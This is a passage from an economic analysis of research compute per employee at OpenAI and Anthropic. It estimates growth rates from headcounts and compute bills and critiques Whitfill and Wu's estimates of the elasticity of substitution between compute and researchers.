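If a lab grows at the same rate every year, the error is the same every year and doesn't affect the growth rate of compute per employee. It does when hiring speeds up or slows down. Suppose a lab triples its staff one year and adds 20% the next, and its compute grows fourfold in the second year. Using closing headcounts, compute per employee grows 3.3-fold in the second year. Using average headcounts, it grows 2.2-fold, because most of the people hired in the first year didn't work a full year until the second.

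A closing headcount is the right choice only when the compute figure is also for a single date, such as the number of chips a lab had on December 31.

### Sales and product staff

Judging by their job openings, research staff make up a shrinking share of the labs' workforces. Denain and Hutcheson found that between early 2025 and March 2026, sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research accounted for 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

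Job openings are a rough guide to staff. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, one listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or to none. But Anthropic has grown so fast that most of its employees are recent hires, so the mix of hiring has a large effect on the mix of staff. If 12% of the 4,360 people it added between the end of 2024 and September 2026 were researchers, then researchers would now make up 28% of the company even if all 940 of the earlier staff were researchers and had stayed. If half of the earlier staff were researchers, the share would be 19%.

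The same method shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Anthropic's research compute cost at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and the company averaged about 3,100 employees over that period.

| Denominator | People | Research compute per person, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 3,100 | $1.9 million |
| Everyone outside sales | 2,400 | $2.5 million |
| Research staff | 730 | $8.1 million |

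The second row assumes that sales staff were 24% of the company, halfway between the two shares of openings. The resulting count is an upper limit on technical staff, excluding engineers who work with customers, because it still includes lawyers, accountants and recruiters. The third row assumes that researchers made up half the staff at the end of 2024 and 12% of the staff added since, which gives about 730 researchers. If the starting share was a third, there were about 570 researchers with $10.3 million of compute each. If everyone was a researcher in 2024, there were 1,200 with $4.9 million each. The 12% is probably too low for 2025, when sales took a smaller share of openings, so the actual number of researchers may be somewhat larger than 730. Anthropic has published nothing that could be used to count the people who have a compute allocation.

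Compute per research staff member is about four times compute per employee. OpenAI's research compute grew less than threefold from 2024 to 2025, even measured in chip-hours. Comparing one lab's compute per researcher with another's compute per employee can therefore easily produce a gap larger than a year's growth.

The drift also affects growth within a single lab. If a lab's research share halves over some period, compute per researcher grows by twice the factor that compute per employee does. AI may be slowing the drift at Anthropic. Wallstreetcn reports that agents and automated reviews have kept the administrative departments there small for a company of its size.

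### Skill and hours

A headcount gives every researcher equal weight, regardless of experience. Anthropic's workforce study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that since early 2025 juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of the technical departments as a whole. The average researcher has therefore become more experienced, and the headcount understates the growth of research labor.

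The effect on the ratio is probably small. If a junior researcher contributes half as much as a senior one, the change from 21% to 14% raises the average contribution by only 4%. The effect could be larger if a few exceptional people account for much of a lab's progress, as the labs seem to believe. Meta reportedly offered a package worth more than $1 billion to one researcher, who left after a year, according to Kabir.

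Economists often adjust for differences in skill by weighting workers by their pay. This works badly for AI labs because so much of the pay is stock. Anthropic's personnel expenses rose 486% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to $3.15 billion, as EconoTimes reports. Anthropic attributed the increase to headcount, but its average headcount grew only about 160%. Personnel expenses per employee therefore more than doubled, from about $460,000 to $1 million for six months. Of the increase in total expenses, $1.9 billion was stock-based compensation and $510 million was cash. Weighting by pay would make Anthropic's staff appear more than twice as skilled after a year, when much of the change probably came from the rising value of its shares.

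Hours matter too, and the available evidence is about how people spend them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. For someone who had ten hours of meetings in a 50-hour week, that takes two hours, or 4% of the week, from other work. Overhead such as building tools to manage AI agents and checking their work also rose, from about 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

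A count of human researchers leaves out AI agents, even if it adjusts for the researchers' skill. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Compute per human researcher then rises partly because AI systems are doing work that new hires would have done.

### The PitchBook counts

Whitfill and Wu use PitchBook's counts of all employees for four labs: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They argue that counting all employees doesn't bias their results as long as the ratio of research staff to other staff stays constant.

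Whitfill and Wu's method needs each lab's research share of staff to stay constant over time. The share can differ between labs, because the formula gives each lab its own baseline. But if a lab's share falls, the method underestimates its growth in compute per researcher. OpenAI's share very likely fell, since it was a small nonprofit research lab in 2016 and was selling ChatGPT to the public by 2024. If its share went from 80% to 40% in that time, compute per researcher grew by twice the factor that Whitfill and Wu's figures show. DeepMind's share may have changed much less, since Google does its selling. The hiring data that show a sharp shift toward sales begin in 2025, after the sample ends, so they can't be used to measure how much the shares changed during the sample period.

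Whitfill and Wu study how strongly labs shift from people to compute as compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper over the period, so if research shares were also falling, the figures understate the labs' shift toward compute. In the version of the formula that uses physical compute, this would make compute and researchers look less interchangeable than they are. In the version that uses near-frontier experiments, the direction of the error is harder to predict, because that version also adjusts for the size of training runs, which grew over the same years.

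The timing of the counts adds further error. PitchBook's figures come out about once a year, and a lab's headcount can double in that time. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 by late that year, so dividing the same compute by the earlier count gives a ratio about twice as high.

For DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, Whitfill and Wu calculate the average wage by dividing total staff spending by the same headcount they use for compute per employee. If that headcount is too high, both figures come out too low, so they appear to move together even when nothing at the lab has changed. This pulls the estimated elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily compute and labor replace each other, toward 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements.

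These errors are probably smaller than the errors in estimated research compute. Whitfill and Wu set every lab's research compute at a third of its training compute in every year, and they call this their coarsest variable.

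## Calculating the ratio and its growth

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier labs with enough public data on both compute and staff to calculate the ratio for more than one year. OpenAI's research figures cover 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's cover 2023 to September 2026, though the 2024 figure is weak. The estimates below are new calculations, and neither lab has confirmed them. Each is compute divided by the average number of employees over the period. For several years, the only staff count available is for all employees, including those who aren't researchers, so the estimates understate compute per researcher.

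### OpenAI

OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023 and a little over 3,000 in November 2025, so its staff roughly doubled each year. If it grew smoothly, it had about 835 employees at the end of 2023, 1,650 at the end of 2024 and 3,250 at the end of 2025. That implies an average staff of about 1,200 in 2024 and 2,360 in 2025.

OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, or $4.2 million per employee. In 2025 it cost about $8 billion, or $3.4 million per employee. Measured in dollars, research compute per employee fell by about a fifth.

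OpenAI's fleet averaged 214,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025. Research used about 74% of it in 2024 and 49% in 2025. That gives 157,000 H100-equivalents for 1,200 people in 2024, or 131 each, and 441,000 for 2,360 people in 2025, or 187 each. Measured in chips, the ratio rose 1.4-fold.

| OpenAI's research compute per employee | Low | Main | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, dollars | $3.3 million | $4.2 million | $5.0 million |
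| 2025, dollars | $3.1 million | $3.4 million | $3.8 million |
| 2024, H100-equivalents running all year | 86 | 131 | 162 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents running all year | 122 | 187 | 268 |

In dollars, the low case for 2024 uses the $1 billion OpenAI reported for research unadjusted, and the high case assumes OpenAI spread the cost over three years. For 2025, the low and high cases put research at 45% and 55% of the cloud bill. In chips, the low case for 2024 assumes OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts include cooling, which Epoch AI says could make the fleet up to 30% smaller. The high case uses the larger fleet implied by OpenAI's spending. For 2025, the cases use the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for the year-end fleet.

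Many of these errors affect both years in the same direction, so the ratio's growth is less uncertain than its level. Measured in chips, the ratio probably grew by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Measured in dollars, the change ranges from a fall of almost 40% to a rise of 14%.

Growth differs between the two units mainly because OpenAI paid much less per chip-hour in 2025 than in 2024. Even measured in chips, growth was modest because OpenAI was shifting compute from research to serving users. OpenAI's total compute per employee grew 2.1-fold a year, from 123 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 234 at the end of 2024 and 536 at the end of 2025. This is the longest series available for OpenAI, but it includes the chips that serve ChatGPT's users, which researchers cannot use for experiments.

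The dollar figure probably rose again in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to Epoch AI. If half of that goes to research and OpenAI reaches its target of 8,000 employees by the end of the year, research compute comes to about $4.7 million per employee, 1.4 times the 2025 figure. If hiring stalled at around 4,500, as the July staff chart suggests, the figure would be closer to $6 million.

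### Anthropic

Anthropic's compute bill is well documented, but the share that went to research is not. Going by Downing's report, research accounted for at least two thirds of the bill in the first half of 2026. This seems to have held in the third quarter. According to Sacra, third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or 1.72 times the compute bill, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion for the whole first half. If serving costs rose in line with revenue, they made up at most 31% of the third-quarter bill.

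Research's share of the 2025 bill is less certain. Epoch AI cites a company projection of $4.5 billion in revenue for 2025. If research took two thirds of the $6.8 billion bill, Anthropic spent 50 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent at most 18 cents. If it also spent 18 cents in 2025, research took 88% of the bill. For 2023, when Anthropic had few customers, 80% is a reasonable guess, but anything from two thirds to 100% is possible.

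Prices are the other unknown. The main case uses $3 per H100-equivalent hour in 2023 and $2 from 2025 on, except that the $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 costs $3. So the third-quarter calculation is:

- $4.86 billion ÷ $2 = 2.43 billion hours
- $5 billion ÷ $3 = 1.67 billion hours
- 4.1 billion hours ÷ 2,208 hours in the quarter = 1.86 million H100-equivalents
- two thirds of these, divided by 4,600 people = about 270 each

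| Period | Compute bill | Average staff | Research compute per employee, dollars a year | Research compute per employee, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | 170 | $2.0 million (1.7–2.5) | 77 (50–145) |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | 1,500 | $3.0 million (2.3–4.0) | 170 (85–350) |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | 3,100 | $3.8 million (3.8–4.6) | 220 (150–410) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | 4,600 | $5.7 million (5.7–6.9) | 270 (180–500) |

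The ranges in brackets combine low and high research shares with low and high prices. For 2026, the main and low cases in dollars are the same because both use the minimum research share, two thirds. The lowest price from 2025 on, $1.30 an hour, is based on Anthropic's bill. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, and did not shrink its fleet, its $3.4 billion bill for the first quarter of 2026 works out to at most $1.32 an hour. The price may be this low because Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's.

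Between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's research compute per employee grew 2.8-fold in dollars and 3.5-fold in H100-equivalents, or about 1.4-fold and 1.5-fold a year. The ratio grew more slowly than Anthropic's compute bill, which quadruples every year, because its staff grew 27-fold over the same period.

Higher prices account for part of the jump in 2026. If the short-term compute cost 50% more than compute under long-term contracts, the third-quarter figure at long-term prices would be $4.8 million per employee rather than $5.7 million. If it cost twice as much, the figure would be $4.3 million, not far above the first half's.

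The table leaves out 2024 because the evidence conflicts. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's that year, which would make it $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion. With about 580 employees on average and two thirds of the bill for research, Anthropic spent around $3 million per employee, the same as in 2025. But a smooth path between the filing's figure for 2023 and the total for 2025 gives only $1.7 billion for 2024, or $2 million per employee. The press reports and the filing may count different costs.

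### Research staff only

The ratio grows faster at both labs if only research staff are counted. If, as assumed earlier, half of Anthropic's staff were researchers until the end of 2024 and 12% of later hires were, its research compute per researcher rose from $4.1 million in 2023 to an annual rate of $16 million in the first half of 2026. That is 1.7-fold growth a year, compared with 1.3-fold per employee over the same period. The 12% is probably too low for 2025, so the 1.7 is probably too high.

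Less evidence is available for OpenAI. If researchers made up half its staff at the end of 2023 and a fifth of its hires after that, its research staff grew about 1.5-fold between 2024 and 2025. Its compute per researcher then rises by 8% in dollars instead of falling by a fifth, and rises 1.9-fold in chips instead of 1.4-fold. Whether the dollar figure rose or fell therefore depends on how fast its research staff grew, which nobody outside the company knows.

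### Comparison with published growth rates

The longest published series is Whitfill and Wu's chart of research compute per employee at four labs, which runs from 2014 to 2024. It contains no independent information about research compute, because they add up the training compute of all the models a lab released in a year and take a third of it:

research compute per employee = training compute ÷ (3 × employees)

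Because the factor of 3 is constant, the ratio's growth equals the growth in training compute divided by the growth in headcount. If a lab's training compute rises fivefold while its staff doubles, the ratio rises 2.5-fold, regardless of any change in its experiments. When a lab releases no major model in a year, Whitfill and Wu carry over the previous year's training compute, so the ratio halves if the lab's staff doubles.

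Whitfill and Wu's rule also sets the level of experiment compute too low, at least for OpenAI. Final runs used a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, so experiments used about nine times as much compute as final runs. The rule puts experiment compute at a third of final-run compute, a 27-fold difference. A constant error in the level doesn't affect their comparisons of changes over time, but a change in the true proportion would, as they acknowledge.

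Compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You. Staff grew about 2.9-fold a year at Anthropic and, since early 2023, about 2.1-fold a year at OpenAI. Dividing spending growth by staff growth shows that compute spending per employee grew about 1.4-fold a year at both labs. The spending includes the compute that serves users.

Modelers of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster, have used growth rates of 1.3 for OpenAI's compute spending and 0.85 for its staff since the launch of ChatGPT. These are continuous rates, measured in natural logarithms, so spending grows e^1.3 = 3.7-fold a year, staff grows e^0.85 = 2.3-fold, and the ratio grows e^0.45 = 1.6-fold. Misreading the rates as annual increases of 130% and 85% would make the ratio grow only 1.24-fold a year. The ratio is again in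 dollars and covers all compute.

Participants in the same debate have also guessed at the growth since AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom. They estimate that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and the number of people working at the frontier by three or four. The ratio would then have risen by four to five orders of magnitude in 13 years, or 2.0-fold to 2.4-fold a year. These are round numbers from memory rather than a dataset, and an error of one order of magnitude in either direction would change the annual rate by about a fifth.

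| Ratio | Unit | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research compute per employee | Dollars | 2024 to 2025 | ×0.8 |
| OpenAI, research compute per employee | H100-equivalents | 2024 to 2025 | ×1.4 |
| OpenAI, all compute per employee | H100-equivalents | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | ×2.1 |
| OpenAI, all compute per employee, from the continuous rates | Dollars | Since late 2022 | ×1.6 |
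| Anthropic, research compute per employee | Dollars | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | ×1.4 |
| Anthropic, research compute per employee | H100-equivalents | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | ×1.5 |
| Frontier AI as a whole, experiment compute per researcher | Physical compute | 2012 to 2025 | ×2.0 to ×2.4 |

The long-run guess is higher than the recent estimates for single labs, partly because of definitions. The long-run guess counts people working on frontier research, while the lab estimates also include salespeople. Correcting for this raises the Anthropic estimate from 1.3-fold to as much as 1.7-fold. Hiring was also exceptionally fast in recent years.

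### Near-frontier experiments

The three forms of the ratio may also have diverged at Anthropic, as they did in the invented lab's table. Anthropic's ratio grew 1.4-fold a year in dollars and 1.5-fold in H100-equivalents. If its largest training run grew fivefold a year, in line with the industry trend, the number of full-scale experiments per employee fell by 70% a year.

OpenAI's research compute per employee can be counted in training runs. At 25% utilization, the company had enough research compute for about 12 runs of 10²⁶ operations in 2024, one for every 100 employees, and about 34 in 2025, one for every 70. Runs per employee therefore rose at a fixed scale. Epoch AI similarly estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. But if frontier runs had grown to 5 × 10²⁶ operations by 2025, OpenAI would have had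 enough compute for only seven that year, one for every 340 employees.

The result depends on how fast the largest run grew. At OpenAI, near-frontier experiments per employee fell in 2025 if the largest run grew more than 1.4-fold. Epoch AI notes that the industry trend rests on little data for closed models after early 2025. Jared Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that Anthropic's runs may have grown much more slowly than the industry trend. If its largest runs are about 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic's research budget in the third quarter of 2026 was enough for almost 100 such runs a year, or one for every 47 employees. That is more runs per employee than OpenAI's budget allowed in 2024 at the same scale.

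In Whitfill and Wu's data, research compute is always a third of training compute, so each lab can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. This form of the ratio, near-frontier experiments per employee, therefore falls as a lab hires, in inverse proportion to headcount. OpenAI's staff doubled in 2024, so by this method its ratio halved.

Some participants in the intelligence-explosion debate guess that the number of near-frontier experiments at a lab has stayed flat or fallen slightly over the past decade, while research staff has grown perhaps a hundredfold. These guesses lead to a similar result, with experiments per researcher falling by almost 40% a year.

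### Differences between labs

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 536 H100-equivalents per employee and Anthropic about 505, including the chips that served users. Anthropic's fleet and staff were both about two thirds the size of OpenAI's. If Anthropic used two thirds of its fleet for research and OpenAI used half, Anthropic had roughly 340 H100-equivalents of research compute per employee and OpenAI had 270. The estimates of both fleets are too uncertain to be sure which lab had more. In dollars per employee, OpenAI was slightly ahead for 2025 as a whole, at $3.4 million to Anthropic's $3.0 million.

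Chip estimates for the other three labs are good, but no headcounts of similar quality are available. To exceed OpenAI's ratio of 536, Google DeepMind would need fewer than about 2,950 employees, Meta Superintelligence Labs fewer than 1,860 and SpaceXAI fewer than 1,150.

Meta is the only one of the five that has made compute per researcher a selling point. When Mark Zuckerberg was recruiting for its new lab in 2025, he promoted compute per researcher and also promised "industry-leading levels of compute", according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents puts Meta's lab fourth out of five in total compute, so it could lead in compute per researcher only by having few researchers. Anthropic had perhaps 640 research staff at the end of 2025, sharing about 790,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,240 each. If Meta used half of its lab's chips for research, it would have exceeded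 that ratio with fewer than about 400 research staff. Because the size of Meta's fleet is uncertain, the threshold could be anywhere from 240 to 660. Zuckerberg's claim is believable for a lab built around a small group of highly paid people, but it depends on whom Meta counts as a researcher.

The ratios can also change quickly because labs rent chips to each other. SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its Colossus 1 data center, which amounts to around half of the compute SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

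The smaller Chinese labs have far less compute per head than OpenAI. At OpenAI's 2025 level of $3.4 million per head, MiniMax's research compute would be enough for only about 42 people and Z.ai's for about 64, but both companies employ hundreds.

University researchers have much less compute still, though nobody keeps a comparable series for them. Olmo 3 came from an institute much better equipped than most university departments, yet all its development and training on H100s took about as much compute as five average OpenAI employees had for research in 2025. A doctoral student with sole use of one H100 all year would have had less than 1% as much compute as one of those employees. The gap is probably widening, because private companies own a growing share of the world's large computing clusters. The gap also means that a method tested at a university may never have run at close to the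 scale at which a frontier lab would use it.

### What could slow the rise

So far, the leading labs' compute has grown faster than the world's total. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock of AI compute tripled, according to Epoch AI. The labs could outpace the total because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and all five leading labs together probably used less than half.

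A lab cannot keep increasing its share of the world's AI compute forever. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20%, and their compute quadruples every year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. They would reach this limit sooner if the other leading labs also grew quickly.

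The effect of slower compute growth on compute per researcher depends on hiring. If a lab doubles its staff each year, quadrupling its compute doubles the ratio, while tripling its compute raises the ratio 1.5-fold. If staff instead grew 2.9-fold a year, Anthropic's recent rate, tripling compute would barely raise the ratio. A limit on chips would cap total research compute but not necessarily the ratio, because labs could hire more slowly.

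Threefold growth in the world's compute isn't guaranteed either. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and total spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs have used up the spare supply, this spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep growing fourfold a year. It thinks that is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If spending stayed flat, it would still add new and better chips for years, but the world's compute would grow by a smaller percentage each year.

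Chip production has also sped up since Epoch AI made that argument in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled its shipments of computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. But Anthropic paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term compute in the same quarter, as a lab might if it could not get enough chips on ordinary terms.

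Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop frontier compute from growing. Anthropic's contracts support this for the near term. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, which are mostly for computing, fall due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Its compute bill for the previous 12 months was about $21 billion. If nearly all of the $70.7 billion is for compute, its compute spending will rise at least 3.3-fold, and the ratio in dollars will rise as long as staff grows by less than that.

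The commitments grow more slowly after the first year. Anthropic projects that it will incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If that total includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the rest averages about $117 billion a year, only 1.7 times as much. Anthropic will surely sign more contracts before then, but it has not yet secured the compute it would need to keep quadrupling.

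## Using the ratio to estimate whether labor and compute are substitutes

Compute per employee has been growing at Anthropic and OpenAI, at least when measured in chips, while chip-hours have become much cheaper relative to salaries. Comparing the two trends can show how well compute replaces people. If a lab gives each researcher far more compute as it gets cheaper, compute can probably do part of the researchers' work. If compute per researcher hardly grows, the researchers probably have little use for extra compute without extra colleagues.

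This is how Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers for physical compute and near-frontier experiments. Better data would not make the two answers agree. Both are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute.

### The production function

A production function is a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu use a standard one, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. The output is research effort, F, and the inputs are research compute, K, and staff, H:

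F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to staff. The elasticity of substitution, σ, sets how easily one can replace the other. Some economists instead report ρ, which is positive when σ is above 1 and negative when σ is below 1. Doubling both inputs always doubles research effort.

Suppose a lab starts with one unit of each input, weights them equally, and then adds staff without adding any compute. Its research effort starts at 1 and becomes:

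| σ | Staff ×2 | Staff ×100 | Unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.50 | 50.5 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If labor and compute are perfect substitutes, the formula adds them. When σ is 1, it multiplies them, so extra staff always help, but each addition helps less than the last. When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, and when σ is 0, extra staff add nothing.

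The table also shows why σ is hard to measure. Doubling staff gives a gain of 33% to 50% for any σ from 0.5 to infinity, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. When staff grows a hundredfold, as it might if AI systems joined the workforce, the result ranges from 2 to 50 over the same range of σ.

Economists have estimated σ for ordinary capital and labor many times. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of AI in developing economies, cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States. Forethought gives a wider range for ρ, equivalent to a σ of roughly 0.45 to 0.87. If AI research were like the rest of the economy, Forethought's range would imply that unlimited research labor on today's compute would speed up progress between 2-fold and 100-fold.

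Forethought doubts that these estimates carry over to AI research. The studies mostly cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labor to capital, so applying them to a thousandfold change is a big extrapolation. They also measure what happens when a firm gets more workers, while AI might provide smarter or faster ones. And AI researchers can test ideas on smaller models, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Forethought thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to σ between about 0.83 and 1.

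### How prices reveal the elasticity

Suppose a lab pays w for each researcher and r for each unit of compute, and wants a certain amount of research effort for the least money. The cheapest mix is the one where the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on researchers. If compute added more, the lab could save money by hiring fewer researchers and buying more compute.

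In the CES function, an extra unit of compute adds γ/(1 − γ) × (H/K)^(1/σ) times as much effort as an extra researcher. At the cheapest mix, this must equal the price ratio r/w. Solving for K/H and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Plotting the logarithm of compute per researcher against the logarithm of relative wages should give a straight line with slope σ and intercept σ × ln[γ/(1 − γ)].

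For example, suppose the price of compute halves and wages stay the same:

| σ | Compute per researcher | Compute spending relative to staff spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | ×6.0 | ×3.0 |
| 1 | ×2 | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | ×1.4 | ×0.7 |
| 0 | Unchanged | ×0.5 |

A rising ratio of compute to labor doesn't by itself show that the two are substitutes, because any lab with an elasticity of substitution (σ) above zero buys more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to labor. They are substitutes if the ratio rises by a larger proportion than the relative price of compute falls, so that compute takes up a growing share of the budget.

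The rule works only if labs minimize costs, can adjust staff and chips freely, and actually face the prices w and r. It also requires γ to stay the same over time.

### Whitfill and Wu's data and results

Whitfill and Wu estimated the slope from 27 firm-years, where a firm-year is one lab in one year. The years they list for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek add up to only 25, so the sample must include two they don't list.

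The staff counts come from PitchBook, and some of the wages come from the labs' financial statements. For the other wages, Whitfill and Wu took the salaries of mid-level research scientists from job postings, news reports and sites such as Glassdoor and levels.fyi, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. The price of compute is the rental rate at each lab's cloud provider, divided by the speed of the chips the lab was probably using. Research compute is a third of training compute, as described earlier.

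The estimate uses a separate constant for each lab, so it depends only on how each lab changed over time. A second, larger standard error comes from adding random noise to each variable based on how uncertain its value was.

In the baseline version, which measures compute in operations, σ is 2.58. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 with the noise added. Even with the larger error, the 95% range is about 1.3 to 3.9, so compute and labor appear to be substitutes.

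The second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, x × K/T, where T is training compute and x, as before, is the gain from extrapolation. One experiment then costs r × T/x. Putting this into the rule for the cheapest mix gives

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

Whitfill and Wu regressed compute per employee on relative wages and training compute, and the coefficient on relative wages gave them an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The standard error was 0.18, or 0.42 with the noise added. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is consistent with zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers would not help without also adding near-frontier experiments.

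### Why the two estimates disagree

The rule for the cheapest mix also says how a lab divides its money:

compute spending ÷ staff spending = constant × (w ÷ price of compute)^(σ − 1)

A lab's compute spending is the same whether economists measure compute in operations or in experiments, but the price per unit differs. Relative to wages, operations became much cheaper between 2014 and 2024, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of operations fell.

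Over the same years, compute took up a growing share of spending in Whitfill and Wu's data. This implies that σ is above 1 if labs are buying operations, which got cheaper, but below 1 if they are buying near-frontier experiments, which got more expensive.

The two versions must disagree as long as their prices move in opposite directions relative to wages. If compute's share had fallen, the baseline would instead have implied complements and the other version substitutes. Better measurements of research compute could change the size of the estimates, but they couldn't put both on the same side of 1. Choosing between the versions requires knowing whether researchers learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size or whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, which spending data can't show.

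Whitfill and Wu offer a test of the baseline, but it is no use with their data because they calculated research compute from training compute. They argue that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the coefficient on relative wages. The coefficient fell from 2.58 to −0.10, which would otherwise seem to count against the baseline.

### Training compute on both sides

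Setting K equal to T/3 has consequences for both regressions. The baseline becomes

ln(T/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

since the 3 disappears into the constant. The 2.58 therefore measures how quickly the labs scaled up the models they released, relative to their headcounts, as compute got cheaper.

In the near-frontier version, ln T now appears on both sides:

ln T − ln H = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

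It cancels, leaving

ln H = σ × ln T − σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Research compute cancels out here too, leaving an equation about hiring. Staff should grow as training runs get bigger and shrink as people become more expensive relative to compute. The cancellation also explains why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation, since training compute makes up most of the variation on the left side and is also one of the explanatory variables.

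Round numbers reproduce the general pattern. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, staff doubles, wages are flat and the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.49. The baseline σ is then ln(5 ÷ 2) ÷ ln 1.49 = 2.3. In the near-frontier version, the cost of an experiment relative to wages rises 5 ÷ 1.49 = 3.4-fold a year, the number of experiments stays constant and staff doubles, so σ is ln 2 ÷ ln 3.4 = 0.57. The same four growth rates, none of which measures experiments, therefore give a σ well above 1 in the baseline and well below 1 in the near-frontier version.

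The constant number of experiments is therefore not enough to make σ zero. More importantly, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the coefficient on relative wages alone. By the algebra above, that coefficient is the negative of the response of headcount to relative wages, with training compute held fixed.

If people become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab in the CES model that keeps its research effort constant cuts staff by σ% times compute's share of the research budget and runs more experiments to compensate. The regression captures the staff cut but not the extra experiments, because Whitfill and Wu hold the number of experiments fixed. If compute's share is two thirds, the one-third rule shrinks the estimate by about a third, so a true σ of 1 shows up as 0.67 and a true σ of 0.5 as 0.33.

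Growth in labs' research effort probably explains the rest of the drop to −0.10. Labs had more money and bigger plans, so they were hiring quickly in the same years that relative wages were rising. If a lab's research effort grew by 0.77% for each 1% rise in relative wages, the regression would give an estimate of 0.67 − 0.77 = −0.10 even if the true σ were 1. The near-frontier result is therefore consistent with both perfect complements and a σ of 1.

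The model also implies that the coefficient on training compute equals 1 − σ, so the same regression could give a second estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu report only the coefficient on relative wages, so readers can't check whether the two estimates match. They warn that the near-frontier result "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute has changed much.

One critic of an early version of the paper objected that its compute figures were too low. By the one-third rule, OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 was about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have cost around $30 million. OpenAI reported spending at least $1 billion on research in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that if true research compute is a multiple of their figure, the slope is still σ, provided the multiple doesn't change with relative wages. This is correct for the baseline, but the multiple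 may well have changed, as it did between generations of Olmo models. If it rose along with relative wages, the baseline estimate is too low.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) nonetheless cites the paper's near-frontier result for the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to research labor and could limit AI progress, though it leaves experiments out of its own model.

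### Other versions of the estimate

Whitfill and Wu repeated their regressions in several ways. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version | Firm-years | σ, operations | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
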